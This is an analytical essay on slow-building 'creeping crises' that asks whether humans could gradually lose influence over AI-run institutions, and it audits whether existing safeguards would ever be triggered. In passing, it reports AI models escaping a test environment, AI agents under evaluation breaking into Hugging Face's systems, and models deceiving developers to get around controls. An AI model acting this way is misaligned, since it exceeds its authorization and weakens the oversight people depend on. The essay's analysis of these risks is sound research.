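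In other cases, officials know about the problem but do too little. WHO counts 173 countries with a plan for dealing with antimicrobial resistance, up from 79 in 2017, so their governments have clearly noticed the threat. But only 22% of countries report that they have both funded their plan and fully carried it out.

An unseen threat needs to be measured, which for drug resistance requires laboratories and regular reporting. A threat that people see but neglect needs someone responsible for it, a budget, and a way to make a worsening trend prompt action. Confusing the two wastes money. Better surveillance does little for a country whose plan has no funding, and a country with a generous budget may buy the wrong drugs if it has no laboratories to test which ones still work. The two failures can also sustain each other, because politicians find it easier to ignore a problem that nobody measures,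 and nobody wants to pay to measure a problem they aren't responsible for.

Alarming warnings can win attention, but they are an uncertain remedy because experts may lose credibility if their figures turn out to be much too high. In 2014, a review projected that antimicrobial resistance could cause 10 million deaths a year by 2050. Naghavi and colleagues note that the figure drew scientific criticism but helped to make resistance a prominent issue. Their own forecast of deaths attributable to resistance, the narrower of their two measures, is about a fifth as high, although the two forecasts do not count exactly the same infections.

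*The challenges experts face during creeping crises* (Policy & Politics, 2024) compares WHO's campaign with that of the United Nations climate convention. WHO's formal, top-down work, led by scientists, made the problem better known but was less successful at getting it onto the political agenda. The climate convention worked more informally and from the bottom up, and a broader coalition of campaigners kept climate change on the agenda. This is some evidence for building coalitions, although the climate has continued to warm during the decades that climate change has been on the agenda.

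Attention can also go to the wrong remedy. Naghavi and colleagues estimate that better care for severe infections and better access to antibiotics could prevent 92 million deaths between 2025 and 2050, including deaths from infections that existing drugs can treat. New drugs against Gram-negative bacteria, a large group that includes many of the most resistant species, could prevent about 11 million deaths from resistance. A campaign that only restricted antibiotics could therefore do great harm where people die because they cannot get them.

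### How people judge gradual change

People can also miss a threat when everyone can see the evidence, because they compare the present with the recent past. Moore, Obradovich, Lehner and colleagues (2019) studied this in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception of climate change*, using more than 2 billion Twitter posts. They compared how much people in each county of the continental United States wrote about the weather in a given week with the county's temperatures that week, in recent years and in a more distant period. Unusual temperatures prompted more posts at first, but fewer once people had experienced them for several years. People seemed to base their idea of normal weather on roughly the period from two to eight years earlier.

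A steady trend may never look remarkable against a reference point like this. Suppose summers warm by 0.03°C a year, and someone compares each summer with the average of those from two to eight years before. The middle of that period is five years earlier, so each summer will seem 0.15°C warmer than normal. In fifty years, summers will be 1.5°C hotter than now but will still seem only 0.15°C warmer than normal. Using climate projections, Moore and colleagues found that temperatures measured against such a moving reference would be hard to distinguish from normal throughout this century. Adaptive baselines in software have the same weakness.

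People might have stopped posting about the heat or cold because they no longer minded it. To test this, the researchers measured the mood of the posts and found that extreme temperatures still made it more negative. "Extreme temperatures still make people miserable, but they stop talking about it," Moore told Kerlin in *Tweets Tell Scientists How Quickly We Normalize Unusual Weather*. So a lack of complaints is poor evidence that a slow change is harmless.

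The study is limited because Twitter users are not typical of the population, and people may stop mentioning something they still notice. Popular Science's *Like a boiling frog, humans quickly normalize extreme temperatures* also points out that the study does not show whether beliefs about climate change are affected. Those beliefs depend on many other things, including politics.

Francesca Gino and Max Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, tested a similar effect on people whose job was to catch cheating. In their laboratory studies, participants had to approve or reject estimates of how much money a jar contained, made by people who had a reason to exaggerate. Some participants saw the estimates become inflated gradually, and others saw them jump all at once. Participants were more likely to accept the inflated estimates when the change was gradual. Gino and Bazerman concluded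 that this was partly because participants failed to notice the change.

This result fits the history of the space shuttle's seals, but it would be unwise to rely on it much without independent confirmation. Harvard University revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 after an investigation found her responsible for research misconduct, which she denies. The 2009 paper was not among the four that Harvard investigated.

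People's standards can also become stricter. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), David Levari, Daniel Gilbert and colleagues showed participants 1,000 dots, one at a time, in shades from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. For one group, half the dots came from the blue end of the range throughout. For another, that share fell from 50% in the first 200 dots to 6% in the last 200. As blue dots became rare, the second group began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple, even when the researchers warned them about this or paid them to be consistent. Similar experiments with threatening faces and unethical research proposals had the same result.

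In the benefits office, this effect could make the override rate misleading. If the AI's drafts improved and serious mistakes became rare, the officers might start changing drafts they would once have accepted, which would keep the rate high. Levari and colleagues also ran the dot experiment in reverse and found that people's idea of blue narrowed when blue dots became more common. If the same holds for mistakes, officers who see more of them may come to regard only the worst as mistakes. In both cases, the officers would be judging each draft against those they had seen recently, and they and their manager might not know that their standard had changed.

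### How far the label stretches

The main objection to the theory is that almost any long-running problem can be called a creeping crisis. Nearly every such problem threatens something people value, has produced a few bad incidents and gets less attention than somebody thinks it should. If a problem has not yet caused a disaster, supporters can always say the crisis is still developing.

Boin and colleagues try to limit the concept of a creeping crisis by excluding chronic problems, such as poverty, congested roads and budget shortages. They also distinguish creeping crises from "wicked problems", which people widely recognise but policymakers find hard to solve. They write that a creeping crisis is new, surrounded by uncertainty and able to mobilise an entire society because of the harm it threatens.

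These conditions help, but Boin and colleagues' own examples do not always meet them. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned about antimicrobial resistance in 1945, so it is hardly new. They list inequality both as a chronic problem and as something people expect to cause a major crisis. They also include COVID-19, which went from a local outbreak to a pandemic in about three months, so "creeping" can apparently mean anything from weeks to generations. It is also hard to tell in advance whether a threat could mobilise a whole society.

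Other researchers question whether "crisis" is the right word for slow threats. *Beyond Crisis and Emergency* (Maloy, 2024) argues that climate change has neither the sudden onset of an emergency nor the decisive resolution of a crisis, and calls it a political epic instead. *Conceptualizing AMR as a creeping disaster in terms of pace and space* (Staupe-Delgado, Engstrom and Cadiz, 2023) describes how outbreaks of resistant infections attract concern that soon fades, but finds it unclear where antimicrobial resistance belongs in research on crises and disasters.

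The label alone is therefore little help in deciding what to do. Poverty, antimicrobial resistance and a pandemic in its first weeks could all qualify if the label is read broadly, and they need very different responses. The theory is more useful when people use it to track a threat's potential damage separately from the attention it gets, and to ask who is responsible for acting if the two diverge.

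## Is the loss of human influence over AI-run systems a hazard of this kind?

Laboratories can count resistant infections, but nobody has a comparable measure of how much influence people have over an economy or a state. The case that people could gradually lose this influence to AI therefore rests mainly on an argument about what would happen if machines did most of the work.

### The argument, step by step

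Kulveit and colleagues make the argument in six claims. The first is that economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, although nothing guarantees that this will continue.

The second claim explains why it has worked so far. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on people. A government needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, so even a dictator has to keep enough people fed and willing to work. A company needs workers and customers. Pay for labour has made up about 60% of US GDP for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%.

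Third, if AI replaces human labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken. A strike has little force against a company that can run without the strikers, and people who earn less have less to spend. A government that automates its police and army no longer has to worry that human officers and soldiers might refuse an order.

Fourth, AI may act on existing harmful incentives more effectively than people do. Companies that profit from compulsive viewing, for example, could use AI to learn much faster what keeps each viewer watching.

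The fifth claim is that a loss of human influence in one system spreads to others. Companies can use their profits from AI to lobby for laws that let them replace more people. Even a good remedy in one system can move the problem to another. If a government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, people could still buy things, but they would depend on the state instead of supporting it, and would have less to bargain with.

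If these losses grow together, they are likely to end in disempowerment. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people might be richer than today but make a shrinking share of the decisions. In absolute disempowerment, they would struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems had outcompeted them for land, energy and raw materials.

Most of the argument depends on the third claim, and the evidence for it is indirect. The main historical example is the "rentier state", a government that lives on income such as oil revenue and tends to be less responsive to its citizens because it needs their taxes less. This supports the general direction of the argument, but Norway has a great deal of oil and remains a democracy, though it was one before it found the oil. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians compete for their votes. A defender could reply that Norway still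 needs nurses, engineers and soldiers, and that no state has ever managed without its people. That is true, but it also means nobody has seen elections fail because a state stopped needing its people.

Supporters also disagree about the mechanism. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who strongly endorses the argument in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, doubts that the link between taxes and representation matters so much. He puts more weight on people's ability to rebel or refuse to work.

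### Decisive and accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause human extinction or a decline from which humanity never recovers. Under the decisive hypothesis, a superintelligent system causes an abrupt, large-scale catastrophe. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes it to collapse.

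A decisive catastrophe has one source, affects almost every part of society and accelerates in one direction. An accumulative catastrophe comes from many AI systems that each disturb only some parts of society. These disturbances reinforce one another until society can no longer correct itself.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Fake content has made public debate nearly impossible, mass surveillance has destroyed trust, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts lead to market crashes, riots and eventually wars. A society in better condition might have recovered from the same attack.

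The gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe differs somewhat from Kasirzadeh's scenario because it needs no final shock. People could lose their influence while basic services keep running and the economy grows. The two hazards need different measures, since a society could do well on either measure and badly on the other. A monitor for Kasirzadeh's scenario would have to track how well society can absorb a shock, while one for gradual disempowerment would have to track whether people can still change what the systems around them do.

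Kasirzadeh also recommends that governments guard against decisive risks through central control of the most advanced AI, and against accumulative risks through a network of bodies that monitor separate sectors and share their data. These bodies would need to detect when the accumulated damage approaches a critical threshold, but she leaves it to other researchers to determine where such thresholds lie.

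### Six features of a slow hazard

The damaged shuttle seals, the spread of drug resistance and the other cases so far suggest six features to look for. The judgments below apply to the hazard as described by those who warn of it, and they don't show that humans are already losing influence.

| Feature | Does the loss of human influence have it? |
|---|---|
| Each step is small | Fits |
| Each step benefits whoever takes it | Fits |
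| No single event marks the change | Fits in part |
| People's standard of normal moves along with it | Unknown |
| There are visible precursors | Fits in part |
| The point of no return comes before the harm is plain | Unknown |

Organisations usually hand work to AI one task at a time. An office might let it sort the post, then draft the easy letters, then draft all of them. Sometimes a company replaces a whole department with AI, but even that is a small step compared with the size of an economy.

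Whoever hands work over to AI usually gains by it. A company saves money, or a ministry clears its backlog. Sometimes the gain is only that a firm avoids losing business to competitors that no longer keep people in charge. However, the people whom AI replaces may lose immediately, and they are likely to complain. This hazard may therefore be harder to overlook than the space shuttle's damaged seals, because nobody lost a job when NASA accepted those.

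The loss of human influence only partly fits the description of a hazard with no single event, because the two scenarios end differently. In both, the build-up has no date that anyone could report, but Kasirzadeh's scenario ends in an unmistakable catastrophe, while the one from Kulveit and colleagues may never produce one.

It is unknown whether people's idea of normal would shift as they lost influence. Kulveit and colleagues point out that culture shapes what people want, so a culture that AI largely produces might change how much influence people expect to have. The weather study showed that people can get used to a gradual change within a few years, but it did not involve AI. Reactance, the tendency to try to regain a freedom that one feels someone is taking away, could instead lead people to resist the loss.

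Possible precursors to a loss of human influence are visible in work and politics. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they have to compete with autonomous AI. If these teams are more efficient but their work no longer reflects the values people would have expressed without AI, important work could gradually move away from those values. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a US opinion poll, 10% of adults had used AI to decide whom to vote for in the coming election or planned to do so. This figure is weak evidence of lost influence, since voters have always taken advice and can stop asking AI whenever they like.

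Some obvious indicators could also be misleading. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first as AI takes over tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. Anyone using wages to monitor human influence would see an encouraging trend until shortly before the collapse.

The most important unknown is whether there is a point of no return and, if so, whether it would come before the harm was plain. Kulveit and colleagues list the location of such tipping points as an open research question. In the benefits office example, the last moment to act comes 40 weeks before the harm only because the example was invented that way. Mowshowitz thinks humanity may already have passed its last realistic chance, but nobody knows how to check whether he is right.

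### Delegation that people can take back

People who hand a decision to AI do not necessarily lose influence over it. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, they may still have effective decision rights, other ways to get the work done, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

The benefits office can still take back control of its decisions after week 40, but too late to prevent the harm. If its 40 weeks of training start in week 60, they will finish in week 100, 20 weeks after too many wrong decisions have started to get through.

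Now suppose the office has dismissed its officers and everyone who could train new ones has retired. The manager still has the legal right to overrule the AI but no practical way to do it well. The same would be true if there were now so many claims that the office could not afford enough officers to check them. A company that could return to human managers only by going bankrupt is in a similar position.

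Delegation is reversible only if people could take the decisions back in time and at a price somebody would pay. That price depends partly on whether other organisations delegate too. One office can hire experienced officers from another, but if all offices delegate at once, there may soon be none to hire. Organisations could therefore become collectively unable to take decisions back, even if each one thinks it could do so.

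### Would people resist?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences objects that the gradual scenarios contain almost no conflict. He argues that Kasirzadeh, and Kulveit and colleagues, include only the feedback that makes the loss worse and leave out the feedback that would slow it down, which comes from people interpreting what is happening to them, organising and fighting back. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and rioters broke threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Opponents of AI have already gone on hunger strike, tried to sabotage models by corrupting their training data, and demanded rules on AI's use through strikes and collective bargaining. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than the textile workers were.

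Jedlička also doubts that the loss would be global. The European Union has stricter rules on AI than the United States and a stronger tradition of protecting workers, while China's government tightly controls the technology and the public debate, so countries could take very different paths. If enough people believed a prediction of disempowerment, they could even act early and keep it from coming true. He uses "social singularity" to mean a break in the course of society that people bring about because they expect advanced AI.

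This is a strong objection to the idea that the loss is inevitable, but it is a little unfair to the work it criticizes. Kasirzadeh's model allows for temporary recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues ask why people would not notice the process and stop it. They answer that the economy, culture and the state put pressure on one another, so people who tried to protect their influence in one would face pressure from the other two.

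The historical examples also support the other side. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct impact of the machine-breaking was often short-lived. Strikes work when employers need the strikers, and AI would remove that need. Resistance may therefore succeed only early on, which would make early warning more valuable. Jedlička also accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest suddenly broke out. In that case, the loss of influence would have been a slow hazard until then.

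### Would institutions slow it down?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to transform society, but at a pace that depends more on how fast people and organisations change than on what AI can do (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026). AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials will still take years because of regulation and safety risks. Professional norms, organisational habits and political opposition cause similar delays. Two of them gave an earlier version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which describes AI as a "normal" technology in the way that electricity and the internet are.

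Such bottlenecks give people extra time and also let a doctor, regulator or manager refuse, so in a society with thousands of them, people have thousands of chances to keep their influence. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi go further in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), denying that even artificial general intelligence promises a "truly post-human bureaucracy". If they are right, states would still need officials, who would keep some leverage.

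The loss of influence is still a slow hazard if adoption is slow, since the steps are smaller and people have longer to get used to them. The risk depends on whether the bottlenecks that slow adoption last. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to weaken them, because a firm or country that removes one gains an advantage over those that do not.

Kapoor and colleagues regard institutions as an important source of stability, but they do not want to keep every bottleneck. They want serious reforms, and they criticise bans on legal advice from AI and resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers. Such reforms may well be good, but their effect on human influence depends largely on whether people could tighten the rules again if the results were bad.

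### Is it too fast to be called slow?

Mowshowitz thinks the word "gradual" is misleading. The process is gradual compared with a sudden takeover, but it may take only a few years. He cites the writer Benjamin Todd's estimate of five to ten years, and thinks the point of no return could come sooner. He also quotes the AI researcher known as Davidad, who expected an irrecoverable loss of control within one to five years but thought human extinction was 10 to 20 years away. By Davidad's estimates, people could lose their influence many years before they suffer the worst consequences.

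A process can be too slow for one safeguard and too fast for another. Suppose, for illustration, that the share of business decisions made by people falls from 90% to 10% in five years. An alarm that compares each week with the last could easily miss a drop of about 0.3 percentage points, but the quarterly drop of 4 points would be hard to overlook. A parliament might need most of the five years to pass and enforce a law. If Mowshowitz is right about the speed, the loss would be easier to measure than a slower one but much harder to do anything about.

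### Unnoticed, or noticed and insufficiently addressed?

The public has noticed AI, and concern about it is widespread in the United States. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports on an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 US adults in late September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. In the poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while only 8% said too slowly. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

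The poll also suggests why concern may not lead to action. Of the respondents, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, 23% preferred the Democrats and 21% preferred the Republicans, so neither party gains an obvious advantage from the issue. Ortutay and Sanders also report that leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, while President Trump opposed one because he feared that China would get ahead.

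But the poll asked about the speed of AI development, and people can answer "too fast" because they fear for their jobs or expect a machine to escape human control. That answer isn't evidence that they have noticed any loss of influence where they work or vote. An officer in the benefits office might tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast and then approve the next forty drafts without reading them carefully.

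AI as a public issue is therefore probably not "unnoticed", but the loss of influence in a particular office, company or ministry may be. For society as a whole, the hazard, if it is real, is better described as "insufficiently addressed". Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping it.

Crises may also keep governments from acting. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) argues that urgent, visible problems crowd out slow, structural ones, and that this would itself cause people to lose influence. Each crisis takes money and experts away from prevention. Analysts who could have forecast the next problem leave because they are constantly pulled away to deal with the current one. As a government's own judgement weakens, it has more reason to rely on AI, and officials then get even less practice.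 Sahoo adds that an AI system could keep applying the values of the year it was set up, long after people had changed their minds.

In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity falls below the level from which it can recover within 15 to 20 years. Common remedies, such as procedures for contesting AI decisions, delay this to between 25 and 35 years but do not prevent it. These figures come from equations, not observed data, and are not forecasts. The equations describe a future in which AI far more capable than today's already allocates public resources.

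The more modest claim, that crises crowd out slow problems, is much easier to believe, because creeping crises that don't involve AI show the same pattern. It may also apply within AI policy. A model's escape from its test environment makes the news and gets a response within weeks, while a ministry's gradual loss of the ability to check its own decisions does not. Sahoo recommends prevention budgets that can't be spent on crises. He concedes that this would waste some money in quiet years, but it would help even if the rest of his theory were wrong.

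### What would decide between the views

Several findings could change how likely gradual disempowerment seems.

| Question | Result that would support the hypothesis | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Do institutions respond less to people once they need less of their work? | Responsiveness falls even where elections continue | Citizens keep as much influence as before |
| Can organisations take decisions back from AI? | Attempts become rarer, slower and more expensive | Organisations do so regularly at a tolerable cost |
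| Does resistance change how employers use AI? | Workers win only while employers still need them | Protections last after that need has gone |
| Do people's standards move? | Concern fades while delegation grows | Concern keeps pace with delegation |

Measuring the time between a new AI capability and its widespread use would help settle the argument about speed. If this delay stays long while capabilities improve quickly, Kapoor and colleagues are probably right about what sets the pace. If it shrinks from year to year, Mowshowitz's view becomes more plausible.

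A single poll cannot answer any of these questions, and answering most of them requires repeating the same measurements over many years. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* suggests that long-term studies, or methods like those used to forecast time series, might detect disempowerment before its worst effects. It adds that researchers first need a formal framework that clearly defines what they are looking for.

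No study can show where a point of no return lies before anyone has crossed it. The nearest substitute is probably to track how long people would need to regain control of the decisions AI systems make for them. If that time grows every year while the expected harm gets closer, people will eventually reach a week, like week 40 in the benefits office, after which they would be starting too late to prevent the harm.

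## Checking whether existing safeguards would ever trip

An organisation worried about a slow hazard can start by checking the safeguards it already has. It can assume a steady decline and work out on paper when each safeguard would respond. This takes no new data and very little mathematics, and it sometimes shows that a safeguard would never respond.

### How to run the audit

The auditor first lists every trigger, noting what it measures, what it compares the measurement with and over what period, and what happens when it fires. The auditor then tests each trigger against the same slow decline and records when it fires, how much has been lost by then, and whether a remedy would still have time to work.

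Two formulas cover most numerical triggers. Suppose a quantity starts at x₀ and falls by d every week. An alarm set at a fixed level L fires after (x₀ − L)/d weeks, so it will fire eventually, though perhaps too late. An alarm that responds to a fall of more than s within w weeks fires only if d × w is greater than s. If the decline is slower than that, the alarm never fires, no matter how large the total loss. An alarm whose reference moves with recent data can fail in much the same way.

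Many legal safeguards respond to a defined kind of event instead of a number. To check one, the auditor can list the events of the decline in order and compare each with the legal definition. The safeguard will never trip if no event fits the definition, and it will trip too late if the first event that fits comes after the harm.

Real declines are less steady than this, and a single bad week can set off an alarm that the trend alone would not have reached. A steady decline is therefore a demanding test, and a safeguard that catches it will probably also catch an uneven decline of the same size.

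### Trading halts and the fall of 2007–2009

US exchanges introduced market-wide trading halts in 1988, after the crash of October 1987, and have changed the triggers several times since. The exchanges' own study, *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), describes the changes.

| Period | One-day fall that triggered a halt | Days with a halt |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 to 1996 | 250 or 400 points on the Dow (at first 12% and 19%) | None |
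| 1997 to April 1998 | 350 or 550 points on the Dow (at first 5.4% and 8.5%) | 27 October 1997 |
| April 1998 to the 2012 reform | 10%, 20% or 30% on the Dow | None |
| Since the 2012 reform | 7%, 13% or 20% on the S&P 500 | 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020 |

The 1997 trading halt shows that a trigger's meaning can change even when its number doesn't. The 350-point trigger equaled a fall of about 5.4% when the SEC approved it in January 1997, but only 4.5% by October. The SEC's staff found that the Dow had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945, and saw little sign of the shortage of buyers that would have justified a halt. An auditor should therefore check what each trigger means today as well as what it meant when it was set.

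The S&P 500 lost about 57% of its value between October 2007 and March 2009 without a market-wide trading halt. When the SEC (2011) announced proposals to revise the circuit breakers, it said they had "only been triggered on one day in 1997".

The audit also shows that a 57% loss spread evenly over roughly 350 trading days would not trip the safeguard, because it amounts to about 0.24% a day. The 10% trigger then in force required a daily fall about forty times as large, and today's 7% trigger would require one about thirty times as large.

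The old rules also became less sensitive as the market fell. At the start of each quarter, the exchanges converted the percentages into points, using the Dow's average close in the previous month. If that average was 10,000, the first trigger was a fall of 1,000 points. If the Dow then dropped to 8,000 before the quarter ended, it had to fall 12.5% in a day to stop trading. The exchanges now recalculate the triggers daily, which removes this flaw.

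The actual decline was far from steady. The S&P 500 closed more than 7% down on several days in late 2008, so today's rules would probably have halted trading on some of them. But a first-level halt lasts only 15 minutes, and the exchanges would have measured the next day's fall from the new, lower closing price. The fact that a safeguard fired during a slow loss doesn't show that it dealt with the loss. In March 2020, the index fell further after trading resumed on each of the four days with a halt.

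Even the effect on sudden panics is uncertain. The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts of March 2020 appeared to have calmed the market without harming it. In *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing of Amendment* (2022), the order that made the current rules permanent, the SEC agreed that the halts had done no apparent harm but found the evidence that they calmed trading inconclusive.

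### The alarm in the benefits office

The benefits office has one alarm, which goes off for the manager when the override rate falls to 5%. The underlying rate starts at 12% and falls by 0.05 percentage points a week, so the trend reaches 5% after (12 − 5)/0.05 = 140 weeks. Too many wrong decisions start to get through in week 80, which is 60 weeks earlier. If the manager begins the 40 weeks of training as soon as the alarm goes off, the officers will be back in practice in week 180, after 100 weeks of unsafe decisions.

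Chance variation could set off the alarm sooner, because the weekly figure varies around the trend with a standard deviation of 1 point. If that variation is normally distributed and independent from week to week, the alarm has about an even chance of sounding by week 111, which is still 31 weeks after the unsafe level is reached. Its chance of sounding before week 80 is less than 1%.

The result doesn't depend on the speed of the decline either. If the rate fell twice as fast, it would become unsafe in week 40 and trigger the alarm in week 70. Any steady fall passes 8% before it reaches 5%, so this alarm always comes after the harm has begun.

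An office might still choose 5% because it is seven standard deviations below the normal rate. The alarm would almost never sound by mistake, so staff would rarely have to explain a false alarm to a manager. The stock exchanges widened their triggers in 1998 for a similar reason.

The audit is useful even though nobody in the office knows about the 8% limit. From it, the manager learns that the only alarm won't go off until the officers are changing fewer than half as many drafts as they used to. Even without knowing what rate is safe, the manager can decide that a drop that large should be examined.

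### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, regulates the most powerful AI models. Its main duties depend on the term "catastrophic risk", which the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident". An analysis for the California State Assembly gives the same wording.

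Suppose a ministry gradually hands its casework to an AI system. Its diary might record that the system began drafting letters, officials stopped rewriting them, the experienced staff retired, and the ministry closed its training course. None of these events injures 50 people or destroys any property. If wrong decisions later ruined the health of several hundred people over five years, the total would far exceed the law's limit, but no single incident would have caused it.

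Deleting only the words "single incident" would not change the result. The model would still have to be giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A model that drafts letters exactly as the ministry asked is doing none of these.

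The law also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also qualify, even if nobody is hurt. The reporting form must include the date of the incident, which would be hard to give if a ministry had gradually lost the ability to do its own work.

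SB 53 imposes some duties on a regular schedule, but they use the same definition of "catastrophic risk". Large developers must send summaries to the state, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. From 2027, California's Department of Technology will also recommend annual updates to the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but its task does not cover the definition of "catastrophic risk".

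### "Serious incidents" under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act comes closer to covering a slow loss. According to the law firm Freshfields' account of the European Commission's draft guidance, the Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights.

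The last of these has no minimum number of victims. A single wrongful refusal of a disabled person's claim might qualify if it breached EU equality law. So the slow decline in the benefits office could lead to a report, though probably only after week 80, when wrong decisions start to get through in large numbers.

The incident report would be about the wrong decision, so the supplier might correct the software without anyone asking why the officers had missed the mistake. Somebody would also have to notice that the decision was wrong, and the officers, who are best placed to do so, are out of practice. Some claimants would complain, but many people who receive a refusal from a public office assume that the office knows the rules.

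artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives the text of this reporting duty, which falls on companies that provide "high-risk" AI systems. A company that provides a powerful general-purpose model has a separate duty to report serious incidents, and the draft guidance does not cover it.

### The risks named in the EU's Code of Practice

The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose models, according to the European Commission. Its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), names four risks that signatories must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

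Despite its name, the code's "loss of control" category doesn't cover this hazard, because the code defines it as people losing the ability to reliably "direct, modify, or shut down a model". The manager of the benefits office could switch off the AI in a minute at any time, but the office couldn't decide its claims well afterwards. Under this definition, people could keep perfect control of every model and still be unable to run the organisations that depend on them.

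Signatories must also look for other risks to society, and the code gives them more latitude in doing so. Its examples include risks to democratic processes and economic security, and risks from concentration of power. Signatories also recognise that they should consider current adoption rates when identifying risks, as someone worried about gradual delegation would want.

The code then lists features that help make a risk "systemic". One is high velocity, meaning that harm can arrive faster than anyone can respond, but none covers harm that arrives too slowly for anyone to notice. A gradual loss of human influence could still have several of the other features, since it might grow with a model's reach, set off further risks and be very hard to reverse.

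A more serious obstacle is that a systemic risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", which the AI Act defines as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. But an office's staff can lose their skills by relying on an ordinary model. A developer could probably find a way to include the gradual loss of influence in its assessment, but it would also have a respectable argument for leaving it out.

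The rules for updating an assessment have a similar gap. Signatories must update their report on a model if its use has changed "materially", but each small extension may be too minor to count. They must also send the EU's AI Office an update on their most capable models at least every six months. This duty does not apply if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have stayed the same, even though people can get steadily worse at checking an unchanged model.

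### Capability thresholds in company policies

AI companies' safety policies fail the audit for the same reason. Their thresholds measure what a model can do, but human influence also depends on what people can still do. In the benefits office, the officers lose practice even if the AI never improves, so their decline would not trip any capability threshold.

Even for the quantity a threshold measures, it may be unclear whether the threshold has been crossed. In February 2026, Anthropic called its uncertainty about its models' knowledge of biology a "zone of ambiguity". An auditor could not establish when such a trigger would fire, or whether it ever would, because that depends on somebody's judgement.

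Anthropic responded to this uncertainty by putting the safeguards in place as a precaution, and in that sense the threshold worked. But it had also hoped that a crossed threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, and it found that its case to outsiders was weak because of its own doubts. It gave two further reasons for changing its policy: governments had been slow to act on AI safety, and one company could not meet the strictest requirements alone.

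The third version of the policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends to the whole industry. GovAI reports that the company kept its existing protections but dropped its commitment to pause. Protection against model theft by states became a recommendation. The new policy also includes regular Risk Reports and a public roadmap of nonbinding safety goals, which the company promises to grade openly.

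Anthropic's new policy sets a much higher threshold for automated AI research than its previous one did. Under the previous policy, the next threshold was a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, and reaching it would have obliged the company to explain in detail how it had made the risks acceptable. The new policy has a single threshold, a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year, which was previously the test for a higher level. An audit of the old policy would therefore be out of date, and anyone who relies on a safeguard should repeat the audit whenever the safeguard's owner rewrites it.

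Anthropic's models were getting close to the threshold when it moved it, but that may not be the only reason for the change. GovAI's reviewers disliked the changes at first but came to accept most of the reasoning, and they point out that the old policy already had an escape clause for cases where competitors did not take similar precautions. They also report Anthropic's argument that the old policy discouraged it from declaring that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could mean very expensive safeguards or even a pause.

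### What happens when the failure is sudden

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face's systems. Under the EU code, a signatory that learns of its model's involvement in a serious cybersecurity breach normally has five days to report it. The signatory must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

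The same event might not have counted as a critical safety incident under SB 53. A break-in that injured nobody and caused less than $1 billion in damage would qualify only if the model had also deceived its developer in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. So a definition can also miss a sudden event if its other conditions are narrow enough.

This mattered less than it would have for a slow hazard, because everyone could see that something had gone wrong, as they could with the escape that led OpenAI to pause its training. After a break-in, officials know which company to question and which records to request. If a ministry takes ten years to lose its ability to check its own decisions, no single event starts the five-day reporting period.

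### The case for keeping thresholds

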